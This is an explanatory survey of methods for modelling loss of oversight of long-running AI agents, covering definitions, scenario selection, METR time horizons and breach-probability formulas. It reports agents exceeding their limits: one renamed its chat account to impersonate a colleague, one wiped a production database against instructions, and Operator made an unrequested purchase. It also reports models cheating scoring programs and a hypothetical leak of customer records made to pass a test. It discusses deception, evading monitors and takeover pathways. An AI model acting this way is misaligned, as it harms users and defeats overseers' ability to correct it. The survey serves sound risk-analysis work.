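# Scenario models of losing oversight of long-running AI agents: methods and limits

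## What loss of oversight means and what a risk model contains

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal by running commands, editing files, calling other software, reading the results and choosing its next step. A long-horizon agent does this for hours or days with few human checks. Loss of oversight means that the people responsible for an agent can no longer see what it is doing, or correct it, in time to prevent serious harm. Severe cases are too rare for analysts to estimate the risk by counting them, so they use scenario models. They write out sequences of events that could lead to loss of oversight and, where the evidence allows, estimate how likely and how harmful each sequence is.

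Suppose a software company asks an agent on a Thursday evening to move the billing system to a new database and repair whatever breaks. The agent has a copy of the code, a login for the company's cloud account and a chat channel to two engineers. It works until Monday morning and takes several thousand actions. The engineers then read a two-page summary and a list of changed files. If they had asked a chatbot for one function at a time, they would have read each answer before using it.

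Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's customers, people had some part in 87% of tool calls (single uses of an outside program by the model) on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One reason Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), however, argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them,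 and that people who face a stream of approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The interruption figures suggest that users still watch, but they don't show whether users stop the agent when it matters.

Access widens too. An agent that only suggests code does no damage until somebody uses the code. The billing agent has to write to a database and change cloud settings, so some of its mistakes take effect outside the files the engineers will later read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the office chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply for its remaining 81 turns. Resetting the agent would not have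 restored the account name.

Errors also come to light later. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median failure began 18% of the way through its run, and the median gap between the start of a failure and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the logs contained information that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of these cases the agents did nothing about it. A language model annotated the runs, and most lasted a few dozen steps at most, so the fractions may not carry over to a job of several days. If they did, the billing agent would go wrong on Friday morning and the effect would show on Sunday evening.

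Passing tests are limited evidence that an agent did what was asked. *SilentSwap*, one of the test sets in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), consists of code that passes the existing tests but departs from the written requirements. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, yet 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones.

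### Competing definitions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar across computer science, psychology and law, counts human oversight as effective when it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. An engineer who approves two hundred requests without reading them does not meet that standard. Most of the literature, however, uses the wider term "loss of control", and researchers disagree about how bad things must get before it applies.

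The strictest definition of loss of control in common use is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a less strict definition, in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit. It studies AI developers that use agents on their own systems, and defines control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to code,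 infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

Other sources define the loss differently. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judge it by whether developers can still reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that some definitions refer to control and others to oversight, and it proposed degrees of loss instead of a single threshold.

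The differences show up when something goes wrong. On Saturday night, the billing agent copies customer records into a cloud folder that anyone on the internet can read, trying to get a failing test to pass. The agent has permission to create such folders. A stranger downloads the records on Sunday. On Monday, the engineers notice, stop the agent with one command and close the folder.

| Definition | Does the weekend leak count as loss of control? |
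|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues | Yes, if one carries their definition over to an ordinary software company. The stop command worked, but only after the harm. |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Unclear. Nobody can call the records back, but the agent had permission to create the folder. |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not. The engineers could still shut the agent down, though one may doubt that they could reliably direct it. |
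| Uuk and colleagues | Arguable. Nobody foresaw the leak, but one surprise does not show that prediction in general has failed. |
| Bengio and colleagues | No. Regaining control took one command. |

A bill put before the US Congress in September 2025 defines loss of control more broadly than any of these. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, a system only has to operate beyond its intended scope to be in a loss-of-control scenario, so the agent that renamed its chat account would qualify. The number of cases could run to thousands under the bill's wording but would be zero under Bengio and colleagues' wording. Any probability quoted for "loss of control" is therefore close to meaningless without a stated definition.

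Loss of oversight has the same time limit as Carlucci and colleagues' definition but is not restricted to AI developers. Because of this time limit, the engineers in the billing example lost oversight on Thursday evening, when they went home with no means of noticing a harmful change before Monday, even though the loss only became visible with the leak. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines the problem by what humans can no longer do, and allows that they may lose control without any AI gaining it.

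### Capability, propensity and setting

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control in their severe sense: AI systems can undermine human control, they tend to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity.

The relevant capabilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising a test as a test, evading monitoring, and copying oneself to other machines. Researchers had seen rudimentary forms of several of these in laboratories by February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* came out. The report judged that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible, because agents still failed on longer tasks and lost track of their own progress. That judgement will probably soon be out of date, since the report also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

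Propensity is how often a model tends to behave in a certain way, not whether it can. A person might instruct an agent to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. This can happen because the training goal was a poor substitute for the real one. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being right. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. An agent that had learned to collect a coin from one fixed spot kept going to that spot after researchers moved the coin. Misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control, because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, strong enough safety measures might still keep a misaligned system under control.

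Bengio and colleagues describe the setting by three features: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels and resources the agent can reach, and what it has authority to do. The billing agent scores fairly high on all three. The same model answering a shop's customer-service questions would have far fewer ways to cause harm, whatever its tendencies.

Bengio and colleagues wrote these conditions for severe cases, in which a system works against the people in charge. They deliberately left out passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow what happens. The conditions suit the severe cases but fit the weekend leak badly, because that agent had no harmful aim and evaded nobody. It made an ordinary mistake where nobody was looking. Carlucci and colleagues argue that loss of control can also arise from the organisation around a model, through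 reviewers who trust the automation too much, gaps in monitoring and rules that loosen over time. An analyst who models only misaligned agents will miss such cases.

The three conditions also depend on each other. People trust a more capable agent more and so give it wider permissions, and Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they learn from. Estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results will therefore probably give too low a number.

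### What a risk model contains

Risk analysts in other industries have a standard way of setting such problems out. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, which answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? In symbols,

$$R = \{\langle S_i, L_i, X_i \rangle\}$$

where $S_i$ is the *i*-th scenario, $L_i$ its likelihood and $X_i$ its consequences. A simpler definition, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets beside this one, multiplies probability by consequence to get an expected loss. The simple version throws information away. Suppose agents at a company have a one-in-ten chance each year of wiping a test database, at a cost of €10,000, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a €100 million disaster. The expected loss is €1,000 a year in both cases, but no sensible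 manager would treat them alike: the first calls for better backups, while the second could end the company. The set of triplets keeps them apart.

Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition to cover uncertainty and completeness, and for AI agents completeness may be the harder of the two. The set of scenarios includes only those somebody thought of. If nobody at the billing company imagined a leak through a public folder, the company's risk estimate will omit it, however careful the rest of the estimate is.

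*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the risk-management group SaferAI, adapts this approach to AI. Its risk models combine scenario building with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm, the damage that occurs. Risk estimation then assigns the steps a likelihood and a severity, in numbers or graded categories. A well-formed scenario names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. In the leak, the hazard is an agent with authority to create cloud folders, and the condition is a weekend without supervision. The events are a failing test, a copied file and a folder open to the public. The safeguard is an alert that might have gone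 to an engineer's phone but did not, and the harm is that a stranger obtains customer records.

The word "hazard" is also used in the analysis of control structures, a branch of safety engineering, where it means a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss when circumstances are bad enough. One hazard on Carlucci and colleagues' list is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model, which can be true before anything has happened.

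Much of what developers publish about the dangers of their models consists of capability scores, which give the share of test tasks a model completes. Touzet and colleagues argue that these scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output, because they don't measure how much harm would occur or how often. If one company runs a model inside a sealed test environment and another gives the same model write access to live payment systems, their risks differ greatly even though the score is the same. The score may help both companies judge whether the agent could complete a certain step of a scenario, but not how often it would try, whether anybody would notice, or what would follow.

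Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They explain that this rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, which comes largely from artificial settings, not how likely loss of control is.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes how something could happen, while a forecast claims that it will happen or estimates how likely it is. Climate scientists have distinguished the two for decades. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, described scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods", and the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* notes that a projection becomes a forecast once somebody labels it "most likely". Readers of AI scenarios often mistake a vivid story for a prediction, and including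 dates makes this mistake more likely. A scenario may be useful even if its author thinks it improbable. For instance, it may reveal that nobody is assigned to read the agent's logs at weekends.

A risk model attaches likelihoods to its scenarios, which goes beyond the climate panel's usage. It differs from a forecast of what will happen because it spreads probability over many paths, most of which will never occur. Its estimates also usually depend on conditions, such as the permissions a company grants or the hours its staff work, and should change when those conditions do.

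Researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply the likelihoods. Touzet and colleagues hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. Where data are lacking, they would use structured expert judgement and give ranges instead of single figures, though they warn that people give numbers more weight than they deserve. Carlucci and colleagues think the procedure fails at every stage for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide the path into measurable steps, no past catastrophe to provide a rate, and no test of propensity mature enough to rely on. Their objection is strongest for the severe outcomes. A company could count how often its agents create public folders and time how long its engineers take to notice. It has nothing comparable to count for an agent that resists shutdown and spreads to other machines. One risk model may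 therefore rest on measurements in its early steps and guesswork in its last, and a single overall figure would hide which steps were guesses.

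## How analysts choose which scenarios to model

Analysts can model only a few of the ways an agent might cause harm, and their choice of scenarios largely decides which safeguards they recommend. The billing company could have prevented the weekend leak with one alert if somebody had thought of the public folder in advance. But the agent took several thousand actions, many of which could have gone wrong in more than one way, and nobody could have listed every way they might lead to harm. Suppose two analysts had looked at the billing agent beforehand. One reads about AI catastrophes, models an agent that copies itself to outside servers, and recommends limits on network traffic. The other reads the company's incident log, models a deleted table, and recommends better backups. Both analysts could estimate their scenarios well and still not prevent the leak.

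### Sampling published scenarios

One way to choose scenarios is to collect and filter published ones. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) gathered 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated the events leading to an outcome, or argued in detail how an AI system could bring the outcome about. They counted it as loss of control if it fitted any one of four definitions, including the one in the EU Code of Practice and a very broad one in a bill before the US Congress. Forty scenarios met both criteria. The team then kept only those concrete enough to put a dollar figure on the outcome, either by matching it to a published estimate for a similar disaster or by making a rough calculation. Of the twelve that remained, four end in human extinction, two in damage to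 critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues plotted the twelve on two axes. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Economic cost stands in for both, on the argument that worse disasters cost more and that disasters which take longer to stop also cost more, as studies of blackouts and recessions suggest. Each axis runs from 0 to 100 in what the team calls arbitrary units, with 0 set at $1 and 100 at $550 trillion. Because the costs differ so widely, the scale is logarithmic:

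$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

Each extra point multiplies the cost by about 1.4. A data leak that cost $2 million would score 43, and a disaster that cost $18 trillion would score 90. The twelve scenarios range in cost from $30 billion to $550 trillion, which corresponds to scores from 71 to 100.

The team derived three degrees of loss of control from this plot. *Deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps with great difficulty. In one of the published scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports before people take the systems offline. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The threshold between deviation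 and bounded loss is $1.4 billion, a score of 62. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and attacks on physical infrastructure. Using the lower figure would not have reclassified any of the twelve scenarios, but it would change the classification of a real accident that cost $500 million.

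Eight scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that people mostly use "loss of control" for events above a certain size. They would classify two real cases as deviations. In one, a coding agent wiped a production database after being told not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

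The inference is weaker than the plot suggests, because the eight-to-four split reflects how the scenarios were selected as well as what the literature contains. Stix and colleagues searched for works on future AI progress and on capabilities that undermine control, and people who write about those subjects have little reason to describe incidents such as a wiped database. The concreteness filter then removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, and it favours outcomes that are easy to quantify. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented for this reason. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humans because it is so uncertain.

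The two axes also rely on a single measurement. Published scenarios contain little information about persistence, so the team used the same cost estimate for both scores, which puts every point on the diagonal. They consider this close enough for these twelve events, but it can be badly wrong for others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, discusses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped to erase almost $1 trillion in US share value. Counting that temporary loss as the cost, which is generous, would give the crash a persistence score of 81, even though prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

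The three degrees are still useful vocabulary, but they suit an analyst of oversight less well because they sort events by how much damage follows. If the billing agent had exposed a nation's medical records instead of one company's customer list, the leak might have moved from deviation to bounded loss, but the engineers would have been just as absent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events, but they set deviations aside for the rest of their report.

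### Combining actors, targets and vectors

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI first generate scenarios by combining an actor who causes the harm, a target that suffers it and a vector, meaning the type of attack. They then discard most of the combinations. They use established lists where these exist. In their worked example, AI-assisted cyberattack, the actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from official US and UK lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors come from an analysis of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Crossing the three lists gives 560 combinations.

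Murray and colleagues start by keeping combinations that have been common in the past and adding a few novel ones for variety. They drop combinations that seem unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. Of the rest, they prefer scenarios in which a language model would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or enable a kind of attack that was impossible before. Cybersecurity experts check the selection before the team estimates any probabilities or damages.

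Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control, although they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. The billing agent shows where the method would need changing. The agent has no obvious place on RAND's scale, because it may write code better than most hobbyists but has no organisation behind it. It also began the job with a login that an outside attacker would have had to steal. Its target was the company using it, or nobody, since it was not trying to harm anyone. The vector was a permission that the company had granted.

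Analysts could fix the lists by replacing actors with the jobs agents do, targets with the systems agents can reach, and vectors with the ways an action can go unnoticed. Six jobs, eight systems and ten ways of going unnoticed would give 480 combinations, about as many as in the cyber example.

The pruning of scenarios is harder to repair. Cybersecurity analysts have years of incident reports, but the record of agents working for days without supervision is short, and much of it concerns models weaker than the ones analysts now have to judge. A filter based on that record would keep scenarios such as wiped databases and unrequested purchases, and drop any that earlier agents were not capable of. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours historically common scenarios, and their first example of what it might miss is an AI agent as the attacker. They defend this bias for a twelve-month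 window, in which they think novel scenarios make up a fairly small part of the risk. That may be reasonable for crimes that people commit with AI's help, but it is less convincing for loss of control, where most of the serious scenarios are novel. Murray and colleagues also note that loss of control does not have a baseline in the usual sense, because there is no level of the risk without AI to compare with.

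### Working from the features of the system

Analysts can choose scenarios without a record of past attacks by starting from the system itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It sorts possible sources of harm and the places harm can occur into four categories: capabilities, or what the system can do; domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity; affordances, meaning the inputs, configurations and surroundings through which the system acts; and impact domains, the parts of society or nature that are harmed. Each category splits into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage of only the top three of these five levels. Assessors must fill in the hazard clusters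 and individual hazards for the system they are assessing.

The billing agent's power to change cloud settings is an affordance. The assessor holds everything else fixed, imagines this power at its greatest plausible extent, perhaps covering every folder the company owns, and works out what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessor then considers harm from competence, where the agent succeeds at something nobody wanted, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people wanted. The leak involved both, because the agent was good at finding ways to make a test pass and bad at noticing who could read the folder. Next, the assessor pairs the affordance with other aspects, looking for harms that neither would cause alone. To complete a scenario, the assessor can trace a path forwards from an aspect to a harm, or backwards from a harm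 to the aspects it would require.

This method looks the most likely of those discussed here to find the public folder, because the assessor has to examine the permission even if no agent has ever misused it. Murray and colleagues object that it produces a "systematic, but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". A system with 40 relevant aspects, for example, would give an assessor 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three to consider. Wisakanto and colleagues do not dispute that listing every harm is impossible. For combinations of three or more, they recommend working from known and imagined threats instead of going through them all, and they offer shallower versions of the assessment to organisations with less time. They also favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

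Assessors still have to decide which paths to follow first. Wisakanto and colleagues tell them to go by a rough sense of severity, informed by comparable cases and prominent threat models. When time is short, assessors are therefore likely to start with the famous catastrophes again, which the taxonomy was meant to prevent.

How thoroughly assessors search for scenarios matters even more because of how they combine the results. They place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a table converts the pair into a risk level. The summary reports the highest level in each group of aspects, so that averaging does not hide a serious scenario. This is sensible, but it means that an extra scenario can raise the reported risk and can never lower it. A team that searched for a month would report at least as much risk as if it had stopped after a day, even though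 the system was the same. Comparing two systems by their summaries is fair only if the assessors searched about equally hard for scenarios in both.

Chin classifies whole risks instead of the parts of a system. He takes six commonly discussed catastrophic risks, two of which are forms of loss of control. He describes each risk along seven dimensions and then draws one causal pathway from hazard to harm for each.

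| Dimension | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency: does the AI succeed or fail at what it does? | Competent | Variable in the profile, competent in the summary |
| Entity: do people, AI or both cause it? | AI | Variable |
| Polarity: one agent or several? | Single agent | Several agents |
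| Linearity: a direct chain or feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach: does the harm spill over to outsiders? | Mostly confined to those involved | Mostly confined to those involved |
| Order: a direct effect or a consequence of one? | Direct | Variable in the profile, direct in the summary |

In the sudden pathway, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. In the gradual pathway, AI displaces human labour until people can no longer afford what they need and lose their autonomy. Chin took the sudden pathway from a work of fiction and explains that arguments for an AI takeover usually treat it as the default result of building superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps. Such arguments are hard to turn into a scenario whose cost Stix and colleagues could estimate, or to break into steps that Murray and colleagues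 could estimate.

The dimensions may be most useful for finding gaps. If each takes only the values Chin defines, there are 192 possible combinations, and his six risks cover only a few. The weekend leak fits neither of his profiles for loss of control, because one agent caused it unintentionally, partly through incompetence, and through a short and direct chain of events. An analyst who filled in the seven dimensions before looking for examples might notice that nobody had modelled this kind of accident. Chin chose the risks because people already discuss them. He says that the list is not exhaustive, that other scenarios are possible for each risk and that he assigns no probabilities. The labels are also matters of judgement, as the two disagreements between his profile and his summary show.

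### Detail, shared sources and surprise

Whichever method an analyst uses, the scenarios that survive tend to be detailed ones, and people judge detailed stories badly. The standard evidence is from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* in 1983. They described a woman named Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. They could not be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events,

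$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A).$$

Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy and found that professionals make it too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, more than three times as high.

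The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and good scenario writers also supply reasons. "An agent copies customer records to a public folder on Saturday night to get a failing test to pass" sounds more realistic than "An agent leaks customer records", but it must be less probable. If the longer version adds five details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, it is about a third as likely as the shorter one.

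Analysts need some detail, because an engineer cannot design an alert against "a leak". It is sensible to use the detailed story to design safeguards, but to judge likelihood for the broad class it belongs to. Murray and colleagues add a reason for judging likelihood broadly, based on their work with experts. Someone who estimates a broad step can draw on unspoken knowledge of many ways it might happen, and splitting the step into specific routes will miss some of them.

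Shared sources are a less obvious problem. Stix and colleagues found some of the works on their list through citations in works they were already reading, which is a normal way to search a literature but tends to lead back to the same authors. At least six of the 130 works came from one organisation, Convergence Analysis, and Dan Hendrycks and Leonard Dung were each the first or only author of at least four. The methods overlap as well. Chin takes the idea of risk pathway modelling, and the contrast between competence and incompetence, from Wisakanto and colleagues. Agreement among twelve published scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not twelve independent judgements about what could happen, though the overlap doesn't make them wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that language models could propose further scenarios for people to sort through. That may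 increase the number of scenarios, but models that have learned from the same literature may well repeat it.

Pruning by plausibility has a different drawback, because it depends on what the analyst believes about the system. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, so an analyst who knew this might reasonably have struck "buys something without asking" off the list. Few people would have thought to list an agent renaming its own chat account after a colleague, as one did in the simulated company described earlier. The filter works well for the hobbyist and the defence target because analysts know a good deal about hobbyists, but they know much less about how a new model behaves on the third day of a task.

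### Whether the set has to be complete

Defenders of scenario modelling accept that every set has gaps. Murray and colleagues write that not all scenarios "can or need to be modeled", provided that those chosen represent a sufficiently large part of the risk. This argument works well where one safeguard blocks many scenarios. If the billing company removes the agent's permission to make folders public, it prevents the leak whether the cause is a failing test, an instruction hidden in a file or a model with a harmful goal. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on this kind of safeguard. They recommend that companies limit an agent's permissions and resources to what its task requires, partly because researchers disagree about which capabilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control. It also helps to narrow the setting, as Apollo Research did in June 2026 when it published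 a map of pathways to loss of control from a single use of AI, the automation of AI research and development.

The argument is much weaker when analysts use the same set of scenarios to show that a risk is small. A missing scenario may do little harm to a list of safeguards, but it counts as zero in a total risk estimate. The standard way to allow for unlisted causes in these models is to add an extra probability, called a leak term. Murray and colleagues left it out of their first version for simplicity, and do not claim to have included every path. To compare their results with a limit on total risk, they would also have to establish how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider class they represent. Past losses give some idea of that relation in cybersecurity, but not for agents that escape oversight. This gap matters to developers who must assess that risk under the EU's Code of Practice.

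A company can check whether its set of scenarios is good enough for choosing safeguards. It could ask engineers who have not seen the list to write ten scenarios, then count how many would get past the safeguards already planned. If none would, another month of scenario writing may not be worth the money. At the billing company, with its network limits and backups, one engineer who thought of the public folder would have shown that the list was too short.

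## How the length of a task changes the risk

After choosing a scenario, analysts have to estimate how likely it is. For an agent that works through a weekend, the length of the task is an obvious place to start, because each action is another chance for something to go wrong. Evaluators have measured how long a task a model can complete, and a short formula converts a number of steps into a probability. Both are easy to misuse, because the measurements concern ability at software tasks and the formula assumes that every step is equally dangerous.

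### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

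METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a program can score, and averages how long the successful ones take. For some tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then gives each task to the model six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program, and correct the scores. The result depends heavily on this step when a model cheats often, because counting those runs as successes would lengthen the horizon.

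Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $p(t)$ is 80%. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be at least 80% reliable only on tasks of about three hours or less.

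METR estimated a 50% time horizon of twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the newer number literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks, and small choices in the analysis start to matter when so few are left. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above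 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a further round of tests, which METR published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the round added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

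### From steps to a probability

Suppose an agent has a chance $h$ of causing a serious breach at each step, and that the steps are independent. It gets through one step without a breach with probability $1 - h$, and through $n$ steps with probability $(1 - h)^n$. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

$$P(\text{breach}) = 1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

If $h$ is 0.0001, the chance is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000. If the billing agent took 5,000 actions over the weekend, the chance would be 39%. These values of $h$ are illustrations, since nobody has measured $h$ for a real deployment.

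When the risk of a breach per run is small, it is close to $n \times h$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $h$ is the chance of a breach at each step. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly doubles its risk, and developers would have to halve $h$ to keep the risk constant. If the length of runs doubled every four months, $h$ would have to fall to an eighth of its value each year. If $h$ instead stayed at 0.0001 while runs grew from 1,000 to 8,000 steps in a year, the chance of a breach per run would rise from 9.5% to 55%.

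Long runs aren't necessarily more dangerous for each piece of work done. A company that needs a million steps of work can have 100 long runs of 10,000 steps or 10,000 short runs of 100. If agents carry on after a breach, the company should expect about 100 breaches either way. Short runs help when somebody reads the result of one before starting the next. Otherwise, splitting the job up lowers the risk per run without reducing the expected number of breaches.

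Analysts also can't infer $n$ from a time horizon, because an agent may write in one attempt what would take a programmer twenty. If an agent took one action for every minute of human work, a 12-hour task would need 720 actions and carry a 7% risk at the same $h$. At five actions a minute, the risk would be 30%.

### Runs that can also end safely

The formula treats a run as continuing to the last step unless a breach occurs, but an agent may also finish early, or give up and ask for help. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) includes these possibilities in the calculation. An earlier experiment sorted agent runs into safe termination, harmless failure and loss of control. Bouke uses somewhat different endings and also models the process that leads to them. At each attempt, up to a limit of $K$, one of the following happens.

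| Event | Chance at each attempt | Does the run end? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised completion | $s$ | Yes |
| Safe stop: the agent says it cannot do the task, or hands it to a person, and takes no further action | $g$ | Yes |
| Scope escape: an action takes effect outside what the operator sanctioned | $e$ | Yes |
| A monitor stops the run | $d$ | Yes |
| The agent tries something outside its scope and the environment blocks it | $a(1 - b)$ | No |
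| Ordinary work | the remainder | No |

The chance of an escape is $e = ab$, where $a$ is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope, whatever its intention, and $b$ is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Bouke cautions that $a$ can vary for the same model, because what an agent attempts depends on what it can reach and what has already been blocked.

"Escape" here means loss of control in a broad sense. It would include an agent that renamed its own chat account without permission. But it might exclude the billing agent's leak, because the company had allowed that agent to create public folders. Whether the leak counts depends on how carefully someone specified the agent's permissions.

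If the chances stay constant, let $c = s + g + e + d$ be the chance that the run ends at a given attempt. A fraction $e/c$ of all endings are escapes, so the chance of an escape within $K$ attempts is

$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{c}\left[1 - (1 - c)^K\right].$$

The probability of a breach never exceeds $e/c$, however large the budget. If an agent can't complete its task, nobody monitors it, and each step has the earlier 0.0001 chance of a breach and a 0.001 chance of a safe stop, the long-run probability of a breach is $0.0001/0.0011$, or about 9%.

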